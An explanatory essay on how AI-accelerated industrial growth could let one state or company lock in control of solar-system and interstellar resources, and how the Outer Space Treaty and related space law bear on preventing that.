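# Preventing irreversible value lock-in if AI enables rapid expansion beyond Earth

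## Value lock-in and the law of outer space

Value lock-in is a point after which the values held by powerful actors are very unlikely to leave a much narrower range than was possible before. Researchers who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence worry about it in several settings, including space, which contains almost all the matter and energy that people could ever use. If AI and robots did most of the work of building more robots and factories, one state or company might spread through the solar system in years rather than centuries, and everyone who came later would have to live with whatever arrangement it had made.

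States have been writing rules for space since 1963, and a few of those rules deal with things a first mover could do that nobody could later undo. These rules might serve as models for limits on AI-driven expansion. Whether they would work for that purpose depends on what lock-in is and what the rules require.

### What lock-in means

Suppose an uninhabited island belongs to whoever lands on it first. Two boats race for it, and one arrives a day before the other because of the wind. The island has cliffs all round and a single harbour, so a few dozen people can hold it against a fleet. Two hundred years later, it still belongs to the first crew's heirs, or to someone who bought it from them, and its customs are the ones the crew chose. This is path dependence, the lasting effect of an early event that could easily have gone otherwise. The crew also had a first-mover advantage, a gain from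 acting first that later actors cannot easily recover.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes the same point about star systems in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. If holding a star system takes far fewer resources than capturing one (defence dominance), a "finders keepers" rule would let the groups that were strongest during early settlement stay strongest indefinitely. An auction would do the same for whoever was richest. Owners might later trade or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. Even an allocation based on careful principles could entrench a mistake if those principles were wrong.

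The usual definition of lock-in comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023). A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a certain time if it was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities remaining. Values are locked in when powerful actors, who could earlier have ended up with many different values, all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. In one of the paper's examples, many independent groups send waves of colonists into space in different directions, and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. No group wins in this example, but the lack of a common authority becomes permanent.

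Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in in terms of probability. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined it, in his book *The Precipice*, by whether key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid his definition because it requires saying who has which options, which is awkward if a society has created beings who do not want to change anything. They concede that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of people who have thought for a long time and remain open to argument.

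MacAskill thinks the term "lock-in" is misleading because it suggests that nobody can change the outcome. In his view, the central cases include ones where people with power could change society but keep shaping it the same way because they want to. Defining lock-in as a state of society that persists doesn't help either. If the United States rather than China (or the reverse) became the dominant power after the arrival of superintelligent AI, its system of government might change a great deal over time, but which country had become dominant could still matter very much. Forethought's essay therefore uses the term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that might easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is. Lock-in is then a high degree of persistent path-dependence, with no sharp threshold.

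Lock-in has no clear starting point, which makes it hard to write rules against. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can make themselves secure for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use those to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Because no single step in this process marks the moment of lock-in, a rule that applied only once lock-in was obvious would come too late.

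Many regimes that were meant to last forever have fallen, which is an obvious reason to doubt that lock-in is realistic. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. But these regimes fell for specific reasons: leaders died, successors had other ideas, armies changed sides, or foreigners invaded. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI able to do every task as well and as cheaply as a person could remove most of these causes. An institution could store its goals digitally, with error correction and copies in many places, have AI systems that share those goals enforce them, and start up an untouched copy of the original system whenever it needed to check for drift. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this is feasible, and say little about how likely it is. They are most confident that the information could be stored, and less confident that an AI's values would stay the same as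 it learned. They are also more confident that a stagnant civilisation could last millions of years on Earth than that one could last billions or trillions of years, which would require travelling through space, where it might meet aliens.

### Four ways an act can be irreversible

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects without unacceptable harm or expense. The obstacle can be physical, legal, strategic or rooted in people's values, and a rule that deals well with one kind of obstacle may do nothing about another.

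Space debris is the clearest physical example of a change that is hard to reverse. A satellite that breaks up at high altitude leaves fragments that can circle the Earth for centuries, and no one has a cheap way to collect them. Microbes that reached Mars on a badly cleaned spacecraft and survived there would be another example.

An act is legally irreversible when it creates a right that others come to rely on. If a state licenses a company to mine a lunar crater, it can cancel the licence in the first year and refund the fee. After twenty years, lenders, insurers and customers will have planned around the licence, and other governments will have issued similar ones. Cancelling it will still be physically possible, but hardly anyone will want to pay for it. Habits can become difficult to change in much the same way. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours warns in *Space governance*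 that a race to put the first people on Mars or the first permanent structures on the Moon could establish uncooperative norms that persist long afterwards.

Strategic irreversibility occurs when one actor gains a lead that no other can close. MacAskill expects AI-driven growth to be fast enough that even a small lead could soon become decisive. This kind of irreversibility is hard for lawyers to address because the leader need not destroy or claim anything, and each step may look reversible on its own.

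80,000 Hours describes a slow route and a fast route to locking in values through space settlement. On the slow route, founding documents shape settlements as they grow over a century or more, much as the US Constitution has stayed in force while the country's population grew more than a hundredfold. On the fast route, someone launches a great many small self-replicating probes at once, and these eventually settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle. Whoever wrote the probes' instructions would have chosen the values and forms of government that the probes bring. 80,000 Hours calls this scenario very speculative, and it is, but it would also leave the least opportunity to correct a mistake.

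### The Outer Space Treaty

The basic law of space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* traces it to a declaration of legal principles that the General Assembly adopted in 1963. Agreement on the treaty followed in 1966. It opened for signature in January 1967 and entered into force that October, almost two years before anyone walked on the Moon. The treaty had 116 parties at the start of 2025, according to COPUOS's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). The Dutch government's record of the treaty, Overheid.nl's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States*, shows that Latvia and Malaysia joined later that year, which makes 118.

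The treaty is short, just seventeen articles in the collection that the United Nations (2002) published. These are the ones that bear on first movers:

- Article I: all states may explore and use space freely, with access to every area of celestial bodies, and must do so for the benefit of all countries.
- Article II, the rule of non-appropriation: no state may make space or a celestial body its own, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means.
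- Article IV: no weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies, and no military bases, weapons tests or manoeuvres on celestial bodies.
- Article VI: each state answers for what its companies do in space, and must authorise and continually supervise them.
- Article VII: a state that launches an object is liable for the damage it does to other parties.
- Article VIII: a state keeps jurisdiction over the objects on its registry, and an object's owner still owns it after it has landed on a celestial body.
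- Article IX: states must show due regard for one another's interests, avoid harmful contamination, and consult before any activity that they have reason to believe could interfere harmfully with others.
- Article XI: states report what they are doing in space, and where, as far as is "feasible and practicable".
- Article XII: parties may visit one another's stations on celestial bodies, on a basis of reciprocity and after reasonable notice.
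- Articles XV and XVI: an amendment takes effect when a majority of parties accepts it, but only for those that accept it, and any party may leave on a year's notice.

Article II matters most here, and states do still defend it. When Colombia ratified the treaty in March 2024, it declared that a segment of the geostationary orbit (the ring above the equator where a satellite stays over one spot on the ground) is part of Colombia. Ten states, including the United States, Russia, Japan and Mexico, objected during 2025. They did so even though Colombia cannot enforce the claim, because in international law silence can count as acceptance, and an uncontested claim can slowly turn into a right. Objecting is an easy way to prevent that. But Colombia has built nothing there, and objections would probably do much less against a state that already had factories running on the territory it claimed.

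No article limits how much of space one state may use, or how fast. The drafters dealt with identifiable acts, such as a claim, a bomb, or a satellite falling on a house, and a lead that grows through lawful steps is harder to identify.

Four more UN treaties followed the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The Rescue Agreement (1968) covers the return of astronauts and space objects, the Liability Convention (1972) covers damage caused by space objects, and the Registration Convention (1975) requires states to register the objects they launch. At the start of 2025, the first two had 100 parties each and the third had 76. The Moon Agreement (1979), which sets demanding rules on natural resources, had 17 parties, and no state that launches its own astronauts has ratified it.

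### Consensus and soft law

New rules for space normally start in the United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS). It dates from 1958, has 110 member states, and works through a legal subcommittee and a scientific and technical one. It takes every decision by consensus, meaning complete agreement, and in June 2026 its members could not agree even on routine business. According to *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026), the session closed without adopting its own report after delegates argued over whether documents should keep using the term "developing countries". That left the committee with no agreed agenda for 2027. Its members still want to keep the consensus rule.

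Consensus gives every member a veto. A state that expects to move first can therefore block a rule aimed at it, and a majority cannot weaken existing protections. But where no rule exists yet, the veto favours the first mover, because states are free to use space by default under Article I of the Outer Space Treaty.

One way round this is soft law, meaning guidelines and political commitments that are not legally binding. A state that ignores a guideline mostly risks its reputation, whereas breaking a treaty breaches an obligation to the other parties. The Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for civil space activity, are soft law, and 78 countries had signed them by late October 2026. The US government likes this approach. "We do not need further legally binding agreements", its delegate told the Legal Subcommittee in April 2026, according to the automatic transcript in the United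 Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. Greece disagreed at the same meeting, saying it wanted a legal framework for space resources and suggesting that it borrow from the regimes for the deep seabed, the radio spectrum and Antarctica.

Soft law can become binding. Most of the non-binding 1963 declaration was treaty law four years later. But soft law can also be slow. COPUOS adopted voluntary guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities in 2019, and in 2026 Martinez found that the committee's expert group still could not agree on recommendations for putting two of them into practice. The committee's consensus rule therefore seems to slow progress as much as the binding force of treaties does. The United States negotiated the Artemis Accords outside the committee, so they did not need its consensus.

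### Five questions for a precedent

A rule can work well for satellites and still be a poor model for limiting a very fast expansion. Five questions help to tell.

1. Does it apply before the act? Article IX requires consultation before a state goes ahead with something that may interfere with others. Article VII comes into play once there is damage. If nobody can repair the damage, only a rule of the Article IX type is much use.

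2. Whose consent does it need? The Outer Space Treaty could enter into force with five ratifications, provided that the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States were among them. A COPUOS decision now needs 110 states to agree, while a company needs permission only from its own government.

3. Can others see a breach in time? Much of the present system relies on states reporting on themselves, and Martinez describes a UN space office so short of money that it struggles to keep its registration records up to date. "In time" is the hard part. An inspection once a year may be plenty for a research station and useless for a factory that doubles in size every few months.

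4. What happens to the violator? The Outer Space Treaty provides for liability but has no court and no schedule of penalties. A fine, or a loss of reputation, deters a state that still needs the others. It may not deter one that expects soon to be out of their reach.

5. Can the permitted act be undone, or does the right expire? A twenty-year lease and a freehold may look identical on the day of signing, but the lease gives later people a second chance. The Outer Space Treaty sets no time limit on the uses it allows, while its restraints can lapse for any party that gives a year's notice. A state could leave the treaty far more easily than anyone could call back a fleet of probes.

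## How a lead in space could become permanent

Nobody can launch self-replicating probes today. The worry is that AI will speed up research, faster research will speed up industry, industry will expand into space, and whoever gets there first will gain a share of it that later arrivals can never win back. The evidence that AI speeds up research is good, but the evidence for each later step is weaker than for the one before.

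### Faster research

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. A small team reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power does not explain the change. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), AI assistance probably accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

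The estimate is a loose one. It runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 times if the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case. METR saw nothing that would stop the pace from rising further, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.)

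*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress would today take perhaps ten times the research labour. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. An AI system's capability depends on computing power and on the efficiency of the methods that use it. AI assistance speeds up only the improvement of methods, so methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises the estimate to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

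In Cotra's simplest extrapolation, the acceleration keeps compounding and AI reaches superintelligence within a year. That would be an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid growth in AI capability once AI does most of the research that improves AI. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, and it may well be, but it starts from a measurement.

### From laboratories to factories

METR's tasks mostly have clear answers and are done on computers, and none involves mining ore. For progress in software to lead to expansion into space, AI has to speed up the rest of technology and then physical production.

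In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to bring a century's worth of progress in technology more broadly in less than ten years. Humanity's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. AI's growth has little effect on total research effort while its share is small. Once AI does about as much research as people do, growth in the total jumps to roughly AI's rate. They concede that progress would be less explosive where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. Building mines in space seems to be that kind of work, at least at first.

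People and institutions would not speed up to match the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. States took four years to turn the 1963 declaration on outer space into a treaty. At ten times the usual pace, forty years' worth of new technology would arrive during a negotiation that long.

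The next stage is the industrial explosion, when physical output grows very rapidly because AI and robots can build more robots and factories. Economies have recently doubled their output about every thirty years. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), estimates that after AI matches people at intellectual work, the stock of machines and factories might double in about a year, and with mature technology in weeks. He also notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much. The course of a race in space depends mostly on which doubling time is right.

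### The growth loop

A fast-growing economy would leave Earth because it would run out of energy here. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and the sunlight that strikes Earth carries about 8,700 times as much, so energy use would reach that level after only thirteen doublings. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) explains that growth can then continue only by collecting sunlight elsewhere, up to the whole output of the Sun. Reaching that limit would take another 31 doublings.

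A Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, could collect its energy. Nobody would need to pay for the whole swarm in advance, because the first collectors would help build the rest. Machines would mine an asteroid or a small planet and turn the material into collectors, which would power more mining.

Suppose an industry in space starts with a billion kilograms of equipment, roughly the weight of three Empire State Buildings, and grows until it has used up a mass equal to Mercury's, 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms. It would have to grow by a factor of about 330 trillion, or 48 doublings. That would take four years at one doubling a month, 48 years at one a year, and more than 1,400 years at today's rate of one every thirty years.

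The loop looks insignificant for most of that time. After 38 of the 48 doublings, the industry has used a thousandth of Mercury's mass. If a treaty took effect when one owner had used 1%, fewer than seven doublings would remain. They would take under seven years at the slower rate and under seven months at the faster one. At the faster rate, they could all happen between two annual meetings of COPUOS, the UN's space committee.

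The standard calculation comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and make a handful of assumptions:

- Collectors deliver a third of the Sun's energy that reaches them as usable power.
- A tenth of that power goes into throwing material off the planet, and processing and waste take the rest.
- Half of Mercury's material is suitable for making collectors.
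- It takes five years to turn mined material into working collectors in orbit.

On these assumptions, Mercury is gone in 31 years and 85 days, and most of it goes in the last four years.

That is fast enough to be worth checking. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre catches about 9 gigawatts of sunlight. A third of a tenth of that, 0.3 gigawatts, goes to launching material. Throwing a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so the panels can launch some 33 kilograms a second. Half of this becomes collectors weighing about four kilograms per square metre. Over five years, one square kilometre supplies the material for nearly 700 more. Six such rounds, or about thirty years, are enough to cover the Sun. The arithmetic holds, and the five years is only a delay. Once the loop is running, the collecting area doubles every eight or nine months.

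Armstrong and Sandberg mention the problem of heat only briefly. Pulling Mercury apart takes at least 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and doing most of that in four years requires an average of over 10²² watts. If the machines on the planet released even a tenth of this as waste heat, Mercury's surface would have to reach about 4,000 °C to radiate it away, well above the boiling point of iron. The last few years of their schedule are therefore probably much too fast, unless builders found a way to remove the heat.

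But an owner could get far beyond everyone else's reach while leaving most of Mercury in place. Removing a thousandth of the planet over four years, with the same wastage, would heat the surface to about 600 °C, which would be difficult for machinery but far more plausible. That material would make a thousandth of a swarm, which would supply about six billion times as much power as humanity uses now.

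Other models are much slower. In *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021), factories on Mars build the solar collectors, and electromagnetic launchers throw them into orbit. When growth becomes exponential depends on how much of the swarm's power goes back to Mars to build more collectors. With 30% going back, exponential growth begins only after 115 years, and with 10% it does not begin within 125. The swarm reaches 10 to 100 terawatts in around 45 years, about half to five times what humanity uses today. On those figures, a head start of a year or two would give very little advantage.

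Armstrong and Sandberg study this remote technology through exploratory engineering, which means asking what known physics allows and what people could plausibly build one day. They expected self-replicating machines and AI to become available "over the next few millennia". Thirteen years later, that seems too long for AI, but self-replicating machines still do not exist. In 1980, NASA had a design for a self-copying lunar factory, and the engineer Robert Freitas designed a self-replicating probe. The probe's copying machinery alone would have weighed 500 tonnes, and making a copy would have taken 500 years, largely because gathering fuel would have been so slow. Companies are now filing plans for data centres in orbit, but satellites built on Earth and launched on rockets do not copy themselves.

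An engineer today has good reason to think the loop is a long way off. The only reason to treat it as urgent is the argument that AI would compress the remaining research into a few years. If that argument is right, the machines could be built before a treaty was in place, even if someone proposed the treaty on the day the machines became feasible.

### What a head start is worth

If two owners double their holdings every year and one starts a year earlier, the first always has twice as much as the second, so exponential growth alone does not widen its relative lead. The lead becomes permanent when the material runs out. The first owner then has two-thirds of it and the second has one-third, and if each can hold what it has, the shares stay that way.

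The table gives the first owner's final share in this simple model. Both owners start with industries of the same size, grow at the same rate and draw on the same finite stock, and nobody interferes.

| Head start | Share if industry doubles every year | Share if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 51% | 67% |
| 3 months | 54% | 89% |
| 6 months | 59% | 98% |
| 1 year | 67% | more than 99.9% |
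| 4 years | 94% | practically all |

A rival that starts late could still catch up by buying more equipment at the outset. With the doubling time implied by Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, it would need about 50 times as much as the first owner started with if it began four years late, and about 140 times as much if it began five years late. If the first owner had spent half a billion dollars on its opening array, the rival would have to spend about $25 billion after four years or $70 billion after five. A large state could afford either sum, but it might find it harder to make and launch that much equipment before the price rose again.

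Rivals would probably see this coming and not wait. A government that understood the arithmetic would be as unlikely to sit out the first year as to give up a century of economic growth. Technology also leaks, and several states and companies might be ready at about the same time. Long head starts therefore seem unlikely, but whether a short one matters depends again on the doubling time. A three-month lead leaves two owners roughly equal if industry doubles every year, but leaves the first with eight times as much as the second if industry doubles every month.

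Rivals might also negotiate, threaten, or try to block launches with debris instead of racing. The table leaves out these responses, all of which make the outcome less predictable. A race in which everyone starts at once is also a problem, because nobody in it has time to ask whether the material should be used up at all.

### Whether Earth would settle it first

A contest for the long-term future could end on Earth, in the solar system or among the stars. One writer informally guesses that there is about a 70% chance it ends on Earth, about a 30% chance it ends in the solar system and almost no chance it ends among the stars. These numbers don't come from a model, but the contest starts on Earth and might end before it reaches space.

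Davidson's essay explains how that could happen without a war. At ordinary exponential growth, two economies keep the same relative size, so if the American economy is eight times the British one today, it will still be eight times as large after a century of equal growth. AI might make growth super-exponential, meaning that the rate itself keeps rising, because output buys more AI and robots, which produce more output. Davidson describes this with the equation

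Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant that sets the pace. Larger economies now grow faster.

Take two economies that follow this curve, one starting at 2 and the other at 1. When the larger has grown tenfold, to 20, the smaller has reached only 1.8, and the ratio between them has gone from 2 to 11. When the larger reaches 200, the smaller is still just short of 2. The leader now has 99% of their combined output, and it took fewer than seven doublings to get there. The Earth has room for about thirteen before sunlight runs short, so a country could in principle leave all the others behind before it needed space at all. (The equation goes to infinity in a finite time, so it can describe only the stretch before some physical limit takes over.)

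Davidson raises several objections to his own argument. Countries trade, so they grow as trading blocs rather than individually. A leader also needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else combined, and the United States has about a quarter. But Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during its industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. No country makes everything it needs, with computer chips the obvious example, but he thinks a leader might accept slower growth for a short time to end its dependence on others.

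Davidson finds the objection that technology spreads fairly convincing. A follower can copy what a leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Even if American companies had the best AI, most of the world's workers and factories would still be elsewhere. Those companies would compete to sell advice to manufacturers in, for example, Germany, and German factories would build the new robots. Preventing this would take a large and well-coordinated effort against the commercial interests of the leader's own firms. Davidson thinks such an effort is most likely from a bloc of allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips. He is unsure whether any country or bloc would reach 90% of world output.

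A bloc that outgrew everyone else would also set a precedent that could be used against its own members. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. People who foresee this may prefer not to form a bloc at all. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government can stop parts of it from breaking away.

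Davidson also considers companies. If a company had a monopoly on the best AI and a trillion dollars' worth of machinery, nine monthly doublings would turn this into $512 trillion, more than the $400 trillion he gives for the rest of the world. He would bet against machinery doubling that fast immediately after AI matches people, and he calls the whole scenario plausible but unlikely. He later became somewhat more open to it because AI might already be far more capable by the time a company tried.

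Rules for space matter even if the contest can end on Earth, because a country could turn a temporary lead in technology into a permanent lead in property. If a country has 90% of world output because its technology is ahead, its share will fall once it runs out of things to invent and the others catch up. But if it takes 90% of the solar system's resources while it is ahead, the others will have only a tenth of the sunlight even after they copy every machine it has.

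Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system. In the simple model behind the table, a country with 60% of the equipment would end up with 60% of the material if everyone started on the same day and grew at the same rate. To get more than 90%, it would also need a head start or a faster doubling time. A rule that made everyone start together would not equalise the shares, but it would stop a small gap in start dates from becoming a huge gap in wealth. The rule would have to bind a country that already had most of the world's output, which would be hard to achieve by treaty.

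### Other stars

Energy needs explain why expansion through the solar system would come before expansion to the stars. A one-kilogram probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light has 5.47 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy, as much as humanity uses in seven or eight hours. Ten billion such probes would need 5.47 × 10²⁷ joules. Humanity would take almost nine million years to supply that much at its present rate of energy use. The Sun, which emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, supplies it in about 14 seconds.

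That figure ignores losses and braking. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that collectors capture a third of the Sun's energy and that launchers waste half of that, which multiplies the time by six, to about a minute and a half. In their own plan, they send forty probes to each of the roughly four billion galaxies they count within reach at this speed, because dust would destroy many probes on the way. The launch takes 24 minutes of the Sun's output.

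Braking takes more energy, because a probe that slows down with a fusion rocket needs so much fuel that it weighs 15 tonnes at launch, even if it travels at only 80% of the speed of light. Launching enough of these probes takes the six hours of the Sun's output that give "Eternity in Six Hours" its title. This assumes that the part that copies itself weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg base that figure on an analogy with living things, since the smallest acorn weighs a gram and can grow into an oak. With a 500-tonne machine, their upper limit, the same launches take about 750 to 11,400 years of the Sun's entire output. So the claim that one owner could send probes to everything within reach in an afternoon depends on a 30-gram machine that can land on an asteroid and build an industry there.

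A faster probe can overtake one launched much earlier, but only if the earlier one travels well below the speed of light. A probe at half the speed of light takes 200 years to reach a star 100 light years away, while a rival at 99% takes 101, so the rival could leave almost a century later and still arrive first. Even light takes 100 years to cover that distance, so nothing launched more than about a year after the 99% probe could overtake it. For an owner launching at that speed, a head start of about a year would therefore fix the order of arrival at every star within 100 light years.

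### Holding what one has reached

An early distribution of star systems would last only if they turn out to be easier to defend than to seize, because otherwise later arrivals could displace the first settlers.

There are decent reasons to expect a settled star system to be easier to defend than to attack. The defender can use the energy of a whole star, while the attacker has to send everything across light years. An attacker 100 light years away sees the defender as it was a century ago. Its weapons take at least another century to arrive, and it waits a further century to learn whether they worked. In the meantime, the defender can repair the damage with local material. A swarm of energy collectors around the star is also a poor target, since it has countless separate parts and no centre to hit.

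None of this is conclusive. A one-kilogram object at 99% of the speed of light carries the energy of about 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice that of the largest bomb ever tested, and, as we have seen, launching billions of them would take little of the Sun's output. Defenders would also have little warning. An attack at that speed from 100 light years away would arrive only a year after the light from its launch, and one from the nearest star about two weeks after. A newly landed probe that has not yet built anything would be easy to destroy, so the first years of a settlement might favour the attacker even if later years did not.

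History also leaves open whether defenders would keep an advantage. MacAskill notes in his Forethought essay that castles and trenches favored defenders only until attackers found a way around them. He thinks advanced technology could make the advantage last, because eventually there would be no new weapons left to invent. But that argument applies only once technological progress has ended, and the first settlers would set out long before then.

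If attack were easier than defence, the early distribution of ownership would not last. Owners would have reason to strike first, and the survivor might take everything, which would also be a form of lock-in. If defence were easier, many owners could coexist safely. That outcome would be more peaceful, and the initial allocation would matter more.

### Three ways to allocate the stars

Under a "finders keepers" rule, shares of the galaxy go to whoever can launch fastest when launching becomes possible. Wealth matters only insofar as it buys launch capacity, and population does not matter. Launching at this scale requires much of a Dyson swarm (a vast array of solar collectors orbiting the Sun), so the swarm's owners would win, and a lead in the solar system would become a lead in the galaxy. The rule needs no institution to run it, so it is also the default if nobody agrees on another.

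An auction would reward wealth instead, so its timing would matter a great deal. In the example with two economies, the richer one has two-thirds of the money at the start and 99% of it a few doublings later, so the poorer one could buy a substantial share at an early auction but very little at a late one. However, buyers at an early auction would barely understand what they were bidding for, and a state could sell for very little what later generations would badly want back. The distribution of power that an auction locked in would also depend heavily on who received the proceeds, which could go to everyone equally or to the government that ran it.

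Any agreed way of dividing up space would entrench something. Equal shares for every state would give Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, as much as India, with well over a billion, and would reward countries for splitting up. Equal shares for every person would give India about a sixth of the galaxy, and the shares would depend on when people were counted. It would also require deciding early whether digital minds count as people. If they did, whoever could copy them fastest would get the largest shares.

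Trading afterwards would not help anyone who had nothing to sell. An agreement would also need an enforcer to stop the strongest parties from launching early, until the probes had landed and established themselves. An enforcer strong enough to do that could probably take the stars for itself.

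## The ban on sovereignty and the right to mine

Any agreement to divide up the solar system would have to start from the Outer Space Treaty, which bars states from owning any part of outer space. The treaty may not prevent a race to grab resources, though, because it also lets every state use space freely, and the United States and several others take this to mean that miners may keep what they dig up. If they are right, a company could get nearly all the value of a territory without claiming it.

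### Two articles that conflict

The dispute over space mining depends on the exact wording of the Outer Space Treaty. In the text published by the FAA (the US aviation regulator), Article I makes space "free for exploration and use by all States". Article II forbids states to appropriate any of it, whether by claiming sovereignty, through "use or occupation", or "by any other means".

The two articles are compatible for most activities. A satellite can use an orbit and leave it unchanged, and an astronaut who walks across a crater doesn't stop anyone from walking there later. The articles are harder to reconcile when someone removes material. If a crew digs up a tonne of lunar ice and burns it as rocket fuel, it has used the Moon, as Article I allows, but it has also permanently taken part of the Moon, which looks a lot like appropriation by use. The treaty doesn't define "use", "appropriation"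 or "celestial body" in a way that would settle the matter.

Supporters of a permissive reading compare mining to fishing on the high seas. No state can own the open ocean, but whoever catches a fish there owns it and can sell it without claiming any sea. In the same way, ice in the ground would belong to nobody, but a miner who extracted it would own it. This is the official US position. At the April 2026 session of the COPUOS Legal Subcommittee, the US delegate said that Article II does not stop states or their licensed companies from owning resources they have removed, according to the United Nations transcript. Canada's delegate argued that if everyone may use space, everyone may use its resources.

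There are good arguments for this reading. Article II mentions celestial bodies but not the resources in them. *Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space* (Su, 2022) takes the article's aim to be preventing conflicts over rival territorial claims, and a company that sells ice makes no such claim. A ban on consuming anything would also make the freedom to use space nearly worthless. According to *Space Mining*, NASA's plans for the Moon rely on water from the lunar south pole for fuel, radiation shielding and life support, because carrying it all from Earth would cost too much.

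On the strict reading, mining is appropriation by use. The drafters listed use among the ways to appropriate, so they evidently expected that someone might take territory by working it. Removing all of a celestial body's material would also mean taking the body. Russia's delegate argued in April that resources are an integral part of outer space, so every rule for outer space applies to them. On this view, a national mining law would not help, because a state that cannot own the Moon has no title to pass on to a company. On the permissive reading, the state passes on no title, because the miner comes to own the ice by digging it up and the state only promises to recognise that ownership.

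The comparison with fishing is also imperfect because ore, unlike fish, does not replenish itself. Even animal populations can run out where anyone may hunt them. James Weddell, a captain who hunted seals in the South Shetland Islands off Antarctica, estimated that ships took 320,000 there in 1821 and 1822. The hunters left hardly any seals, and they did not need to govern the islands to do so.

If Article II's only purpose is to stop states from quarrelling over land, the permissive reading is the better one. If it is also meant to leave something for countries that arrive late, the strict reading becomes more persuasive, and Article I supports it by requiring that the use of space benefit all countries. Neither reading deals well with how much may be mined. Read literally, the strict one would forbid a crew to drink a litre of lunar water, while the permissive one has no obvious point at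 which a miner has taken too much. Germany's delegate took a middle position in April, treating limited use of resources for a mission as well grounded in the treaty and anything broader as an open question.

Legal opinion on mining is also divided. The International Institute of Space Law's *Space Resources* finds that a consensus seems to have emerged in favour of allowing extraction, while the European Society of International Law's *Space Mining in Practice* describes the question as highly controversial among states and experts. Lawyers agree more about owning land. According to The Space Review, most think that nobody, including private companies, can own a celestial body. A company therefore cannot avoid Article II on the grounds that it is not a nation.

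### How practice has moved

The way states apply a treaty can change what it means. Under the general law of treaties, later practice counts towards interpretation if it shows that the parties agree on the treaty's meaning. A state that favours the permissive reading therefore has a reason to act on it publicly and see whether anyone objects.

States first took material from the Moon for science. Apollo astronauts brought back 382 kilograms, and three Soviet probes brought back about 300 grams. The United States gave tiny pieces to more than a hundred countries, whose acceptance of these gifts implied that the United States owned the material. In 1993, Sotheby's sold three specks of the Soviet material to a private buyer for $442,500. These are precedents for owning lunar material, but weak ones for mining it. Article I protects scientific investigation separately, and removing a few hundred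 kilograms of rock made almost no difference to what was left for others.

The larger change came in 2015, when the US Congress gave American citizens the right to possess, own, transport, use and sell any space resource they obtain. The same act disclaimed US sovereignty over any celestial body. The right covers material that someone has "obtained", so it gives no claim to ore in the ground. Luxembourg followed in 2017 with wording closer to what Article II forbids. The French text of its law makes space resources "susceptibles d'appropriation" (capable of appropriation), and Article II forbids the appropriation of celestial bodies. The United Arab Emirates provided for permits to own and trade space resources in 2019, and Japan set rules in 2021 for how licensed companies acquire ownership. Japan then gave permission to ispace, a Tokyo company that builds lunar landers.

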